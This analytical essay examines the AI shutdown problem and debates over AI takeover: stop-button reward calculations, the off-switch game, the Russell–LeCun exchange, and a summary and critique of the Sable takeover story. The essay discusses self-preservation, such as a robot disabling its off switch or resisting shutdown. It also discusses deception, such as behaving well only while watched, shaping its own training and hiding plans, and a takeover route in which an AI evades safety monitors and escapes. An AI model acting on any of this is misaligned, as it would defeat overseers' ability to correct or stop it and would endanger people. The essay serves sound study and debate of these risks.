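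He might then make being off worth slightly less than tea. In an online discussion of the video *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, one viewer complained that Miles had considered only "oversimplified ways we would never do things". Another replied that if being off is even slightly less desirable than tea, the robot crushes the baby. The reply is correct if disabling the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If disabling it reduces the reward by 0.05, a reward of 0.9 for being off can work. With a 0.3 chance of being switched off, and ignoring the effort of making tea, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, while disabling it is worth 0.95.

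With the baby back, the chance of a press rises to 0.9. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, so the robot disables it after all. A higher reward would fix this, but it has to stay below the value of the tea, or the robot will switch itself off. The workable range is about 0.06 wide in this example, and shrinks to about 0.001 if the penalty for disabling the button is only 0.001. The owner would have to know how much the robot values tea to that precision.

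A third viewer proposed making the robot think long-term. If the button just puts the robot to sleep, and the robot expects to resume its task when it wakes, being switched off only delays the tea, so the robot has less reason to resist. But an owner who has just seen his robot head for a baby will probably change its goal before waking it, which for the robot is as bad as staying off.

If the button is out of the robot's reach, the robot can control it only by influencing the owner. A robot that prefers making tea to being switched off can behave gently around the baby until the owner stops watching. Miles compared this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly when they detected an emissions test. A robot that prefers being switched off can frighten the owner into pressing the button.

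Hiding the button works on a robot that doesn't know how people build robots. A robot with general knowledge may work out that its makers probably fitted a button somewhere, and even a suspicion can be enough for it to act. Suppose it values making tea at 1 and being switched off at 0. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden button, and a 30% chance that its owner would use one, its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so it still gains by giving up 0.05 to find and disable the button. Hiding the button also gives the robot a reason to conceal what it has worked out.

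*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a LessWrong post, gives a more general reason why these repairs fail. We want a robot that will take some trouble to make good tea instead of weak tea, but none to cause or prevent a press. Suppose good tea is worth 1 and weak tea 0.8. A robot that scores every outcome with a single number must also score being off. If that score is 0.9, the robot has a reason to prevent a press when it expects to make good tea, and to cause one when it expects to make weak tea. Removing both reasons would require a score equal to both 1 and 0.8, which is impossible.

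The post then considers a robot with no ranking between being off and either kind of tea. Even this robot might block the button on some mornings when the tea would be good, and press it on an equal number of mornings when the tea would be weak. The button gets pressed as often as before and the tea improves on average, but the owner no longer decides when the robot stops. It is unsettled whether a design can rule this out. A commenter developing such a design thought it could, because resisting takes resources that the robot could use for its goal, and a robot with suitable preferences would therefore always prefer not to resist.

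### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

Russell's own answer is to change the robot's goal rather than its off switch. The robot should try to do what its owner wants, while being unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, works this out in a simple game.

Suppose the robot needs space on a table for the tea and is considering throwing away a pile of newspapers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants them gone, which would make the action worth +2 to him, and a 40% chance that he is saving them, which would make it worth −2. The owner knows which is true. The robot can throw them away without asking, ask him first, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it asks and he is saving the newspapers, he switches it off.

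| Robot's choice | He wants them gone (0.6) | He is saving them (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Propose and wait | +2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 0.8 more than acting because the owner stops the action in exactly the cases where it would be harmful. The robot keeps its off switch working because it can learn something about the goal it is pursuing when the owner presses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This resembles the standard result that free, accurate information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average.

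The robot can gain from waiting only if the owner's decision to press the switch depends on what the owner wants. If the robot were shut off at random, as in a power cut caused by lightning, it would learn nothing from the shutdown, and waiting would never be better than the better of its other two choices.

A robot that is very confident gains little from waiting. Say it is 99% confident that the newspapers can be thrown away. Acting is then worth 1.96 and waiting 1.98, so the owner's veto adds only 0.02. That is enough to make the robot wait if the owner never makes mistakes. But if he gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 1.78, and the robot throws the newspapers away without asking. The original robot, which was 60% confident, would still wait for this owner, because waiting would be worth 1.0 and acting 0.4.

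With equal amounts at stake on both sides, the robot defers if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the robot relies on its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and if that estimate is far too low, it will also refuse to defer to a sensible adult. Miles discussed a closely related approach in a later video, and Summify lists the same drawback, that an overconfident AI might override the button because it believes it knows better.

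Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. A robot with far more doubt than its evidence justifies would be safe to switch off but not much use, and the paper finds that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what its owner wants only from his decision. If it could learn this by reading his letters, it might disable the switch, read them, and then decide for itself.

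*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) criticises how the original paper handled human error. The original treated the person as an irrational player and calculated the robot's best action only under assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes that Wängberg and colleagues considered unrealistic. In their version, chance picks the person's preferences and the person knows the result. The technical criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the newspaper example, which needs none of those assumptions.

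The biggest limitation of the off-switch game is that its robot already aims to do what is best for its owner. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser came out of development with a different goal, so it could be very unsure how to make the most paperclips and still have no reason to ask anyone what they want. The game shows how a robot that serves its owner can avoid acting against his interests by mistake, but not how to build such a robot.

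### Russell and LeCun

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, thought the worry was misplaced. In 2019 he and Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, published an article arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the argument that followed on Facebook.

Russell replied with a deliberately simplified formal model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A character labelled "human" has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the best plan in this model necessarily includes pressing the button, with no hatred or survival instinct involved. He was right about his model, provided that pressing the button carries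 no penalty.

LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics. He answered that such a robot's self-preservation would disappear as soon as it had delivered the coffee, and that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said people could add new terms to its objective when something went wrong, just as they educate children and pass laws for adults. If that failed, he argued, machines are physically vulnerable, and a second machine built solely to stop the first would beat it, given similar computing power. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he agreed was true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

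The first of these answers works for a single errand, because the owner can switch the robot off without resistance once the coffee is on the table. But it doesn't protect the baby, who is in danger before the tea arrives, and it doesn't apply to ongoing jobs. Elliot Olds, who started that part of the discussion, had asked about an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that is never finished.

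Adding new terms to the objective runs into the original problem, because a robot that would disable the button would also have a reason to block changes to its goal. LeCun's remedy therefore works for machines that can't block it, or that people have already made corrigible. He said they might disagree mainly about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems whose objectives nobody could modify.

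Zador disputed Russell's claim about the best plan, arguing that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful because they may retaliate. The tea example supports him if, say, an attempt to disable the button has a 40% chance of provoking the owner into destroying the robot. The attempt is then worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, which is less than the 0.7 from leaving the button alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the switch. The owner would then be unable to switch the robot off to save the baby, and Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes researchers are trying to avoid.

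Russell and LeCun had one real case to argue over. Russell said that the objectives of social media systems, such as maximising clicks, showed that people do put wrong objectives into powerful machines. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and that correcting bad side effects as they emerge is normal. Russell took this as proof that the first objective had been wrong. Both were right, because the example shows that competent people choose bad objectives and can correct them when the system has no way to resist. It can't show what would happen if the system could resist.

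Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a coffee robot able to kill without also teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. But she called value alignment, giving machines goals that match human values, "still a research challenge". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving it, while Russell was unwilling to take such a risk with humanity's survival. Bengio also worried that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. LeCun saw no need to hurry because essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was reasonable in 2019, but companies now run autonomous agents, and researchers have seen language models resist shutdown in experiments.

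In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, who has worked on the mathematics of power-seeking, saw good points on both sides but doubted that people had significantly changed their minds. He thought they should have debated how likely it is, given a system's environment and possible goals, that seeking power is its best plan or that it learns to seek power. Russell's model shows that there is a case in which seeking power is the best plan. LeCun and Zador were in effect saying that such cases are rare, which doesn't contradict Russell.

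### One story, two machines

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a LessWrong post written in response to the exchange, finds LeCun's defence weak as stated and tries to build a better one. It argues that listeners imagine the coffee-fetching robot as two very different machines at once.

The post describes two robots. The first, the Javan Roomba, is named after the robot vacuum cleaner. It is a small machine with a cup holder on top that comes when someone says "Fetch the coffee!" Its programmers have already settled what counts as coffee and how to carry it. It can't consider freezing the coffee to avoid spills, because they never gave it that option. The second, the Promethean Servant, can carry out requests that nobody trained it for, from asking Sandra about a meeting to finding a cure for Alzheimer's. It has to work out whose coffee the speaker means, how much to bring, and that a downloaded photograph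 of a cup won't do.

Russell's toy model is a machine of the simple kind. "Fetch the coffee" and "switch off the human" are English labels on actions that the program could equally call A and B. But the labels make listeners imagine a servant who understands the words. They then have to believe that it answers every question about coffee correctly but misjudges whether a fetch still counts as a success if someone dies. According to the post, this is an odd combination to expect. A system that uses general principles to learn what people mean might acquire at least some safeguards without being given them separately, because the principles it uses to rule out travelling via Timbuktu may also rule out killing anyone.

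The argument can be tested on each machine, starting with the simple one. If it has an action that removes obstacles without penalty, it will remove a person as readily as a chair. Someone could die, but only as people die in badly guarded factory machinery. An engineer can read the list of actions before switching the machine on and delete the dangerous one. The machine also won't protect its off switch unless somebody has put the switch, and some way of affecting it, into its model of the world. In *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021), Miles gives a thermostat as an example of a very simple agent. A thermostat does nothing to stop you from unplugging it, although he says it "will fight you, in a sense", because it turns on the air conditioning if you warm the room.

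Russell's mathematical point still holds for the simple machine, though most of the danger is gone. It shows that a machine doesn't need a built-in survival instinct to resist shutdown, and in the exchange Russell insisted that this was all he had been saying.

The servant's model of the world does include its off switch. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Miles contrasted the servant with the Go program AlphaGo, which, like AlphaZero, models only the board and so can't take account of being turned off. A system that reasons about the world in general can plan around being turned off, which becomes "the equivalent of a Go move". This restores the danger, but the calculation needs a different goal, because the servant doesn't pursue coffee for its own sake. It fetches coffee because someone asked, and "switch yourself off" is another request. If it really aims to do what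 people ask, obeying that request is a success, so the 0.3 chance of a press is no longer a loss.

Someone who still thinks the servant is dangerous has to argue that its real goal differs slightly from doing what people ask, as one commenter on the post did. In the commenter's example, the servant's makers have given it the goal of satisfying requests, and it pursues this as far as it can. It fetches coffee perfectly and patiently explains how, while in the basement it engineers a race of beings that constantly make requests that are easy to satisfy. It will eventually kill its owners to free up resources for these beings, and it lies if the owners ask what it is doing down there. The robot that frightened its owner into pressing the button has the same fault, since both manipulate people to get a better score.

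The basement story is consistent, but it needs more than Russell's simple mathematics. The servant must have a flawed goal, pursue it without limit and hide this from people who can see only its good behaviour. The coffee case gives no reason to believe any of this, although such a servant would also make excellent coffee. The post also says that the servant must be somewhat unsure what a request means, which is close to Russell's own safeguard. The commenter replied that the servant would then maximise over all the meanings it found plausible, so the outcome would depend on how it judges plausibility, and getting that right may be about as hard as writing down human values.

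On balance, the objection succeeds against anyone who treats the coffee case as proof that a capable assistant would kill for coffee, but it doesn't show that the assistant is safe. The remaining dispute is whether a system that learns to understand requests will also come to care about them in the way people intend, which was Garfinkel's question about the helicopter.

Another commenter used an analogy to explain why LeCun's confidence was still misplaced. In the analogy, someone has proved that typing random characters into a certain computer will probably make it explode and kill you. It would be foolish to start writing your next paper on it just because you don't plan to type random characters. You would first want to know what makes it explode. A second person thought LeCun probably pictured a computer that is harmless except for a narrow range of stupid inputs. The real disagreement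 seems to be whether dangerous goals are rare and obviously stupid or include many that look sensible. Ordinary competence will avoid them only in the first case.

### "More or less any definite objective"

Russell's wording became more careful. In the *Vanity Fair* interview, he said a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. His book *Human Compatible*, published in the same year as the Facebook exchange, says we can expect AI systems given "more or less any definite objective" to act in advance to preserve themselves.

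"Definite" excludes the robot in the off-switch game, which lets its owner stop it because it is unsure of its objective. "More or less" allows for exceptions among definite objectives. The clearest exception is the goal of being switched off, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) builds a proposal on it. The robot that pressed its own button as soon as it started was useless for making tea, but Conitzer suggests using the same behaviour as a safety device.

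The AI's main goal would be to shut itself down, and its second goal, if it couldn't do that, would be to do useful work. Its makers would keep it in a deliberately weak enclosure, with an easy off button just outside and a much stronger enclosure around both. An AI too weak to get out would carry on making tea, but any ability that would worry its makers should also let it reach the button. For example, they might set up a public website that shuts the AI down when it visits, so an AI that gained free access to the internet could switch itself off immediately.

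Conitzer doesn't claim that this is foolproof. The AI might blow up the world to make sure it stays off, or create other powerful systems to check that the shutdown worked. It could also gather power while still unable to reach the button. So a machine that seeks its own shutdown is an exception to Russell's rule about self-preservation, but it could still be dangerous.

People may also defeat the device themselves. If the AI shut itself down, its makers might strengthen the inner enclosure and start it again. Conitzer has a similar worry about the ordinary off switch, that people may be tempted to keep enjoying an AI's benefits when they ought to stop it. On Clearer Thinking, Connor Leahy, who campaigns for controls on AI, retold the coffee story and then gave an argument he considered better, that people won't press the button because the value of their companies depends on deploying these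 systems widely. By the tea calculation, a robot whose owner will never press the button has no reason to disable it, so the owner couldn't learn from its good behaviour what it would do if he tried to press it.

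## The Sable story, and predicting an ending without the steps

Leahy worried that people wouldn't press the button because they profit from the machine. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a takeover story in which people keep an AI named Sable running because it is treating their cancer. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book in September 2025 to argue that governments should ban further work towards superintelligence.

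In the plot, as summarised in SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic has just trained Sable, an AI that has a long-term memory, thinks in lists of numbers instead of words, and gets better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve some famous mathematics problems. The company has trained safety monitors to recognise dangerous thoughts, but during the night Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the monitors miss its first thoughts about escape. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on the night's work, so while solving the problems it repeats certain thoughts to make the training build them into the version Galvanic sells.

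Customers' copies of Sable then start working together. They steal the files that make up the model, get hold of computers and money, befriend lonely people and sabotage rival AI companies. Sable doesn't yet know how to make itself much cleverer without changing its own goals. It can't kill everyone either, because it needs people to maintain the infrastructure it runs on. So it engineers the release of a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes a dozen kinds of cancer about a month later. Humanity runs Sable on every available chip so that it can design a cure for each patient, and robots take over the jobs of the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself, and becomes a superintelligence that no longer needs people. It probably kills the remaining people deliberately, but they might instead die as a side effect when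 its power plants boil the oceans.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer only the ending of the Sable story as a real prediction. In the book's coda, they say humanity doesn't stand a chance against superintelligent AI if the race to build it continues. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning can't. They accept that any single path is very unlikely, as the conjunction rule implies, but they think the outcome is easier to predict because many paths lead to it.

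The steps are therefore an illustration, and the ending is a forecast. Combining the two is fine, but the forecast needs support from outside the story, because a novelist can make any plot end badly.

### Why the invented details are there

The authors explain many of their choices on the website. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that readers might otherwise think Sable succeeded only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. They answer the opposite question, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, by saying they expect real companies to blunder sooner and more often.

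The story's slow middle was a choice too. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped straight to superintelligence. It argues that such jumps do happen in history, as when people woke up to the news that an atomic bomb had destroyed a Japanese city, but that readers would have found a fast story less plausible. It gives the example of a real headline from 2025 that nobody would have accepted in a novel: Elon Musk's company xAI released a pornographic anime companion and won a contract from the US Department of Defense while its chatbot was calling itself Hitler.

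They are right about the headline, but it is also a reason not to rely on the story. If true events can sound absurd, how plausible a story sounds is a poor guide to what will happen, and a reader who finds the Sable story convincing has learned little about how likely it is.

The most pointed criticism of the Sable story is of what Yudkowsky and Soares call a "parallel scaling law", which makes Sable cleverer when it runs on more chips. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book calls this a deus ex machina, a device that arrives from nowhere to make the plot work. The reviewer, who had worked on a rival scenario called AI 2027, expects many competing AIs to improve gradually over several years, which would give people time to study them, whereas Sable goes from safe to dangerous in one night. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a leap is likely, it is their main disagreement with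 more moderate people and they should defend it at length. Otherwise, he can't see why they included it, except to "rig the game in their favor".

One way to judge this is to take the device out and see whether the story still works. 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind the cancer drug story, did something like this when it retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the video's makers, AI in Context, lists the changes. In the video, Sable thinks in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and retrains itself directly instead of manipulating Galvanic's training. The makers changed these details partly for simplicity and partly to bring Sable closer to current systems. They conclude that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation.

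If they are right, the leap is incidental to the takeover. But, as with the paperclip maximiser, a story without the leap needs another reason why nobody stopped the AI in time. An AI that thinks in words leaves a record that staff can read, and one that improves over several years will probably make some clumsy attempts first. The authors reply that companies already scale up AIs that show plenty of warning signs. That could well be true, but it is a claim about how companies behave, which people can check without the Sable story.

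### Losing to a chess engine

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that you can predict an ending without predicting the steps. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. You can't predict its moves, they write, but "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call".

This is correct about chess. If you could predict each of Stockfish's moves, you could play those moves and would be as strong as Stockfish. A weaker player should therefore expect to lose without being able to predict the moves that beat him. If he refuses to believe he will lose until he has seen the exact sequence, he is asking for something that only a player as strong as Stockfish could provide.

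Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess, show how confident the prediction can be. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, 10 has the exponent −2, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

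In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, a rating of 2,853 and the chess engine Stockfish 14 an estimated 3,549. With a rating gap of 696, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games. titotal, a much weaker player, calculated a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen, but thought the real odds depended more on whether Carlsen was drunk, and called such estimates somewhat crude when the gap is very large.

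The joke has a serious point, which is that when a formula predicts near certainty, the remaining doubt comes mostly from things the formula leaves out. If Carlsen turned up too drunk to beat anybody once in a thousand games, titotal's chance would be at least 1 in 1,000, more than twenty times what the formula gives.

With Stockfish, even that doubt is small, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence in general. A rating summarizes past results, and strong engines have played enormous numbers of games. The rules are known and don't change halfway through. Both sides start with the same pieces. We also know that Stockfish plays to win, because its programmers built it that way.

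A superintelligence has no rating, since nobody has ever played against one, so the authors rely on other mismatches. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they point out that a modern army would easily defeat one from the 1800s and that humans came to dominate every other species. The reviewer accepts these but prefers an example from her own home, in which a five-year-old with superglue all over his hands is astounded that his mother can work out what happened. She thinks human plans to trap a superintelligence would fail in the same way, for reasons their makers couldn't see.

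These mismatches are better evidence than a story, because they happened or are at least based on things that did. But the winners had advantages besides intelligence. A modern army has better weapons and an industrial economy behind it, and a parent owns the house, buys the food and is physically stronger than the child. In any contest between humans and AI, humans would start with material advantages like these.

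Even a perfect chess analogy would support only part of the book's case. The Argument's reviewer finds three premises that the authors state openly: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. She also finds that they hardly defend two others, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs.

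The Stockfish example is relevant to whether a superintelligence could win, and perhaps to whether plans to contain it would work, but not to what it would want. Chess players also train with engines. An engine that would easily beat a club player can show her where she went wrong, and its skill works against her only when it is her opponent. The Argument's reviewer was unsure, both before and after reading the book, whether people could shape an AI's wants well enough for it not to kill us.

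### Playing without a rook

An escaped AI would begin with far fewer resources than its opponents, who have armies, banks, laboratories and the electricity supply. Chess can show how much skill makes up for such a disadvantage, because a strong player sometimes gives a weaker one "odds" by starting without a piece.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another very strong engine, run several versions that play anyone on the website Lichess at piece odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives an expected performance of 2,300 to 2,500 for the version that starts without a rook, on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Putting the midpoint, 2,400, into the Elo formula gives the following expected scores for three human players. The column for a full set of pieces uses Stockfish's estimated rating.

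| Human player | Against an engine with all its pieces (3,549) | Against an engine without a rook (2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (1,100) | 0.000001 | 0.0006 |
| Master (2,200) | 0.0004 | 0.24 |
| Carlsen (2,853) | 0.018 | 0.93 |

These numbers are rough because they come from two different engines, the 2,400 is the developers' expectation rather than a match result, and a rating earned against engines may not carry over exactly to games against people. Still, one missing rook seems to turn a hopeless contest into an easy one for the best human and to make no practical difference to the amateur, who would score less than a point in a thousand games. The result therefore depends on the size of the skill gap and the size of the handicap, not just on which side is cleverer. Nobody has measured the gap or the handicap for humanity and a superintelligence.

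A bigger handicap doesn't make the engine harmless. Leela Chess Zero (2026) describes a challenge in which the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. Its operator offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games, with about three minutes per player in each game. Humans make more mistakes at that speed, so the handicap that makes a game fair depends partly on how long the human has to think. In a contest with an AI, people's greater resources would likewise count for more if they had years to respond rather than an afternoon.

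The engine also had to learn to play with a handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary networks (the parts of the program that judge positions) got worse quickly as the developers removed more pieces. When bishops were missing, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence". The developers later tuned a network for odds games, and it reportedly played much better (Leela Chess Zero, 2024). *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* counts about 698,000 games for just the version that plays without a queen.

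A system can be superhuman in the situations it has trained for and still misjudge an unfamiliar one. Hiding from its own makers would be unfamiliar to most AI systems, and an AI that failed the first time might not get another chance. Yudkowsky and Soares partly account for this by including games and tests of deception in Sable's training.

Unlike a chess player who starts without a rook, an AI can reduce its handicap by acquiring new resources, and much of the Sable story is about how it does so. Sable steals, earns wages as a remote worker, recruits people who don't know whom they are working for, and finally persuades humanity to hand over every chip. The handicap matters most at the beginning, when the AI owns nothing and can't risk being caught.

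### Hidden facts and slow experiments

Chess players can see the whole board, but the world is full of facts that nobody has written down, such as whether an engineer will happen to check a particular log on a given day. Intelligence helps in guessing these facts, but there is a limit to how well anyone can guess them.

In the story, Sable operates unnoticed for about five months between its public release and the virus. If it had a 99% chance of avoiding detection each day, its chance of lasting 150 days would be 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, it would need a 99.93% chance each day. A cleverer system would make fewer mistakes, but some of the risk would come from accidents it couldn't foresee. A defender of the story can reply that detection wouldn't necessarily stop Sable. Staff might explain a strange log entry as a bug, and their company might decide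 that stopping to investigate would cost too much.

Luck doesn't always favour the weaker side, though. A poker player who wins 55% of hands has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 hands, and more than a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Similarly, even a modest advantage in skill becomes decisive if a takeover consists of thousands of small steps and failing at any one of them does little harm, but not if everything depends on one or two steps. In the Sable story, one failed theft hardly matters because there are many ways to steal money, but an early discovery of who was behind the virus could have ruined the whole plan.

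Chess engines can also practise millions of games before they meet an opponent, because a computer can work out the result of any move almost instantly. Sable's virus causes cancer after about a month, so finding out whether a design works in a living person takes about that long. Running a thousand tests at once would provide more information, but no sooner. If each round of tests depends on the results of the one before, five rounds take about five months, however fast the designer thinks.

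The authors answer this for the later part of the story, when the superintelligence develops tiny factories in about a week. They say that things move only minute distances at the scale of molecules, so experiments are fast and a great many can run at once. This may be right about some chemistry, but it doesn't make a human body respond any faster. A better answer is that a good enough thinker needs fewer experiments. The physicist Michael Nielsen notes in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that AlphaFold and similar AI systems surpassed the best human scientists at designing proteins just by training on public data. But people had gathered those data over decades of slow laboratory work, so AlphaFold also shows how much an AI can depend on earlier experiments.

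The objection makes the chess prediction less certain but doesn't reverse it. Hidden facts slow humans down too, and humans, unlike the AI, wouldn't yet know they had an opponent.

### Mechanize's charge

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in November 2025, work at the AI company Mechanize. Their complaint about allegories is part of a more serious charge that nothing we could observe today would count against the book's theory.

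They have an obvious commercial interest. Their essay opens by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world, and the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want would ban that kind of work. This is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false. Nielsen thinks explanations from self-interest are too glib on both sides, since people who profit from AI also want to stay alive.

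Barnett and his colleagues ask for a theory with evidence behind it, one that also makes predictions about weaker systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. Engineers, for instance, can say that a bridge will collapse under a hundred-ton lorry without driving one across, because they have tested the strength of steel on smaller loads. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* finds no equivalent of those tests. In the book's chapter arguing that AIs will have alien goals, it counts a fictional dialogue of about 800 words and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary chatbot called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar complaint, calling the book's case a "daisy chain of thought experiments".

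The Mink stories show why the charge has some force. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, Galvanic trains Mink to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and puts people in cages, where they have to chat with it and act delighted. In the next, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the real ones. In the third, it prefers strings of nonsense to conversation, and in the last, it prefers angry partners to happy ones. The stories are meant to show that nobody can tell in advance which inner alignment failure the training will produce. But if any strange goal confirms the theory, and a friendly chatbot might be hiding one, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

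Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour proves little because companies train chatbots until they sound friendly, so a chatbot would say it is here to help whatever it wanted. Barnett and his colleagues answer that you could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

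The biscuit example is a good reply to an unsupported suspicion, but a weaker reply to this one, because we know a lot about why people bake for their colleagues, and very few poison them. If the colleague had been chosen by a process that rejected everyone who didn't bring biscuits, we could infer less about her character from the biscuits, but they still wouldn't be evidence of poison.

Barnett and his colleagues also attack the theory behind the parables, which, like the sweet drinks example, compares AI training to evolution. They argue that natural selection could act only on genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI systems, adjusts every number that determines a network's behaviour. They think gradient descent is closer to how a child learns. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns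 lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

S.K., who answered the essay point by point in a LessWrong comment, said that the same kind of upbringing has never reliably prevented sex outside marriage. Both examples seem right. Upbringing is good at producing the opinions people express, but less good at controlling what they do when they are tempted and think nobody will find out. With AI, people are worried about behaviour under temptation.

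### Learning from mistakes

The two sides disagree most about whether people can learn from failures before one kills them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work after it, on the first attempt.

Barnett and his colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp gap and, like Garfinkel, think smaller failures would come first. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, powerful enough to cause trouble but not to take over. They argue that cars and planes became safer because people corrected problems as they appeared, and that OpenAI made its models more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way, without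 any single discovery that solved alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the suggestion that progress may be slow with another parable. If you enslaved young dragons, it would hardly matter whether they grew up quickly or slowly, because the adults would look at each other, nod and roast you. Barnett and his colleagues object that nobody knows whether slow growth makes dragons easier to tame, since there are no dragons. The parable assumes, without showing, that nothing the owners learn from the young dragons will help with the adults, but it does illustrate the worry clearly. A young dragon has the same reason to behave well as the tea robot that is gentle only while its owner is watching.

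S.K. makes the same point without using dragons, arguing that no existing AI could survive without people, so none would gain anything by destroying humanity. On this view, we should expect today's chatbots not to plot against us, whether or not they would later. This reasonably answers the claim that today's chatbots refute the theory, but it doesn't support the theory either. S.K. responds less convincingly to the charge that Yudkowsky's theory only explains events afterwards, replying that nobody knows a goal that would be safe to give a powerful AI. That may be true, but it doesn't address the charge.

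A commenter on a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* posted to an effective altruism forum wrote that Yudkowsky had anticipated people who would accept only empirical evidence. But Yudkowsky didn't meet the demand for evidence by anticipating it, and Barnett and his colleagues had answered the theoretical arguments as well. Still, the commenter is right that an argument can be good before anyone has tested its conclusion. Whether Yudkowsky's argument is good depends on whether people would learn too little from failures in the middle stage, and the Sable story obscures this by skipping that stage.

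### What each side should count against itself

Neither side gives a list of observations that would change its mind, but each has said enough for others to work some out.

Barnett and his colleagues call hidden hostility implausible because there is no specific evidence of it, and they trust the cycle of releasing a model, finding problems and fixing them. The discovery that a widely used model had been secretly pursuing a long-term plan against its makers should count against their view. So should fixes that work on one generation of models but fail on the next, more capable one, or a single training run that produces a huge, unexpected leap in ability. Isolated cases of flattery or cheating at tests wouldn't trouble them, since they already accept these as real problems.

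But their own theory is also hard to refute. They classify the misbehaviour seen so far as human rather than alien, and almost anything harmful that an AI does will resemble something a human has done. To make their theory testable, they would have to say in advance what alien behaviour would look like.

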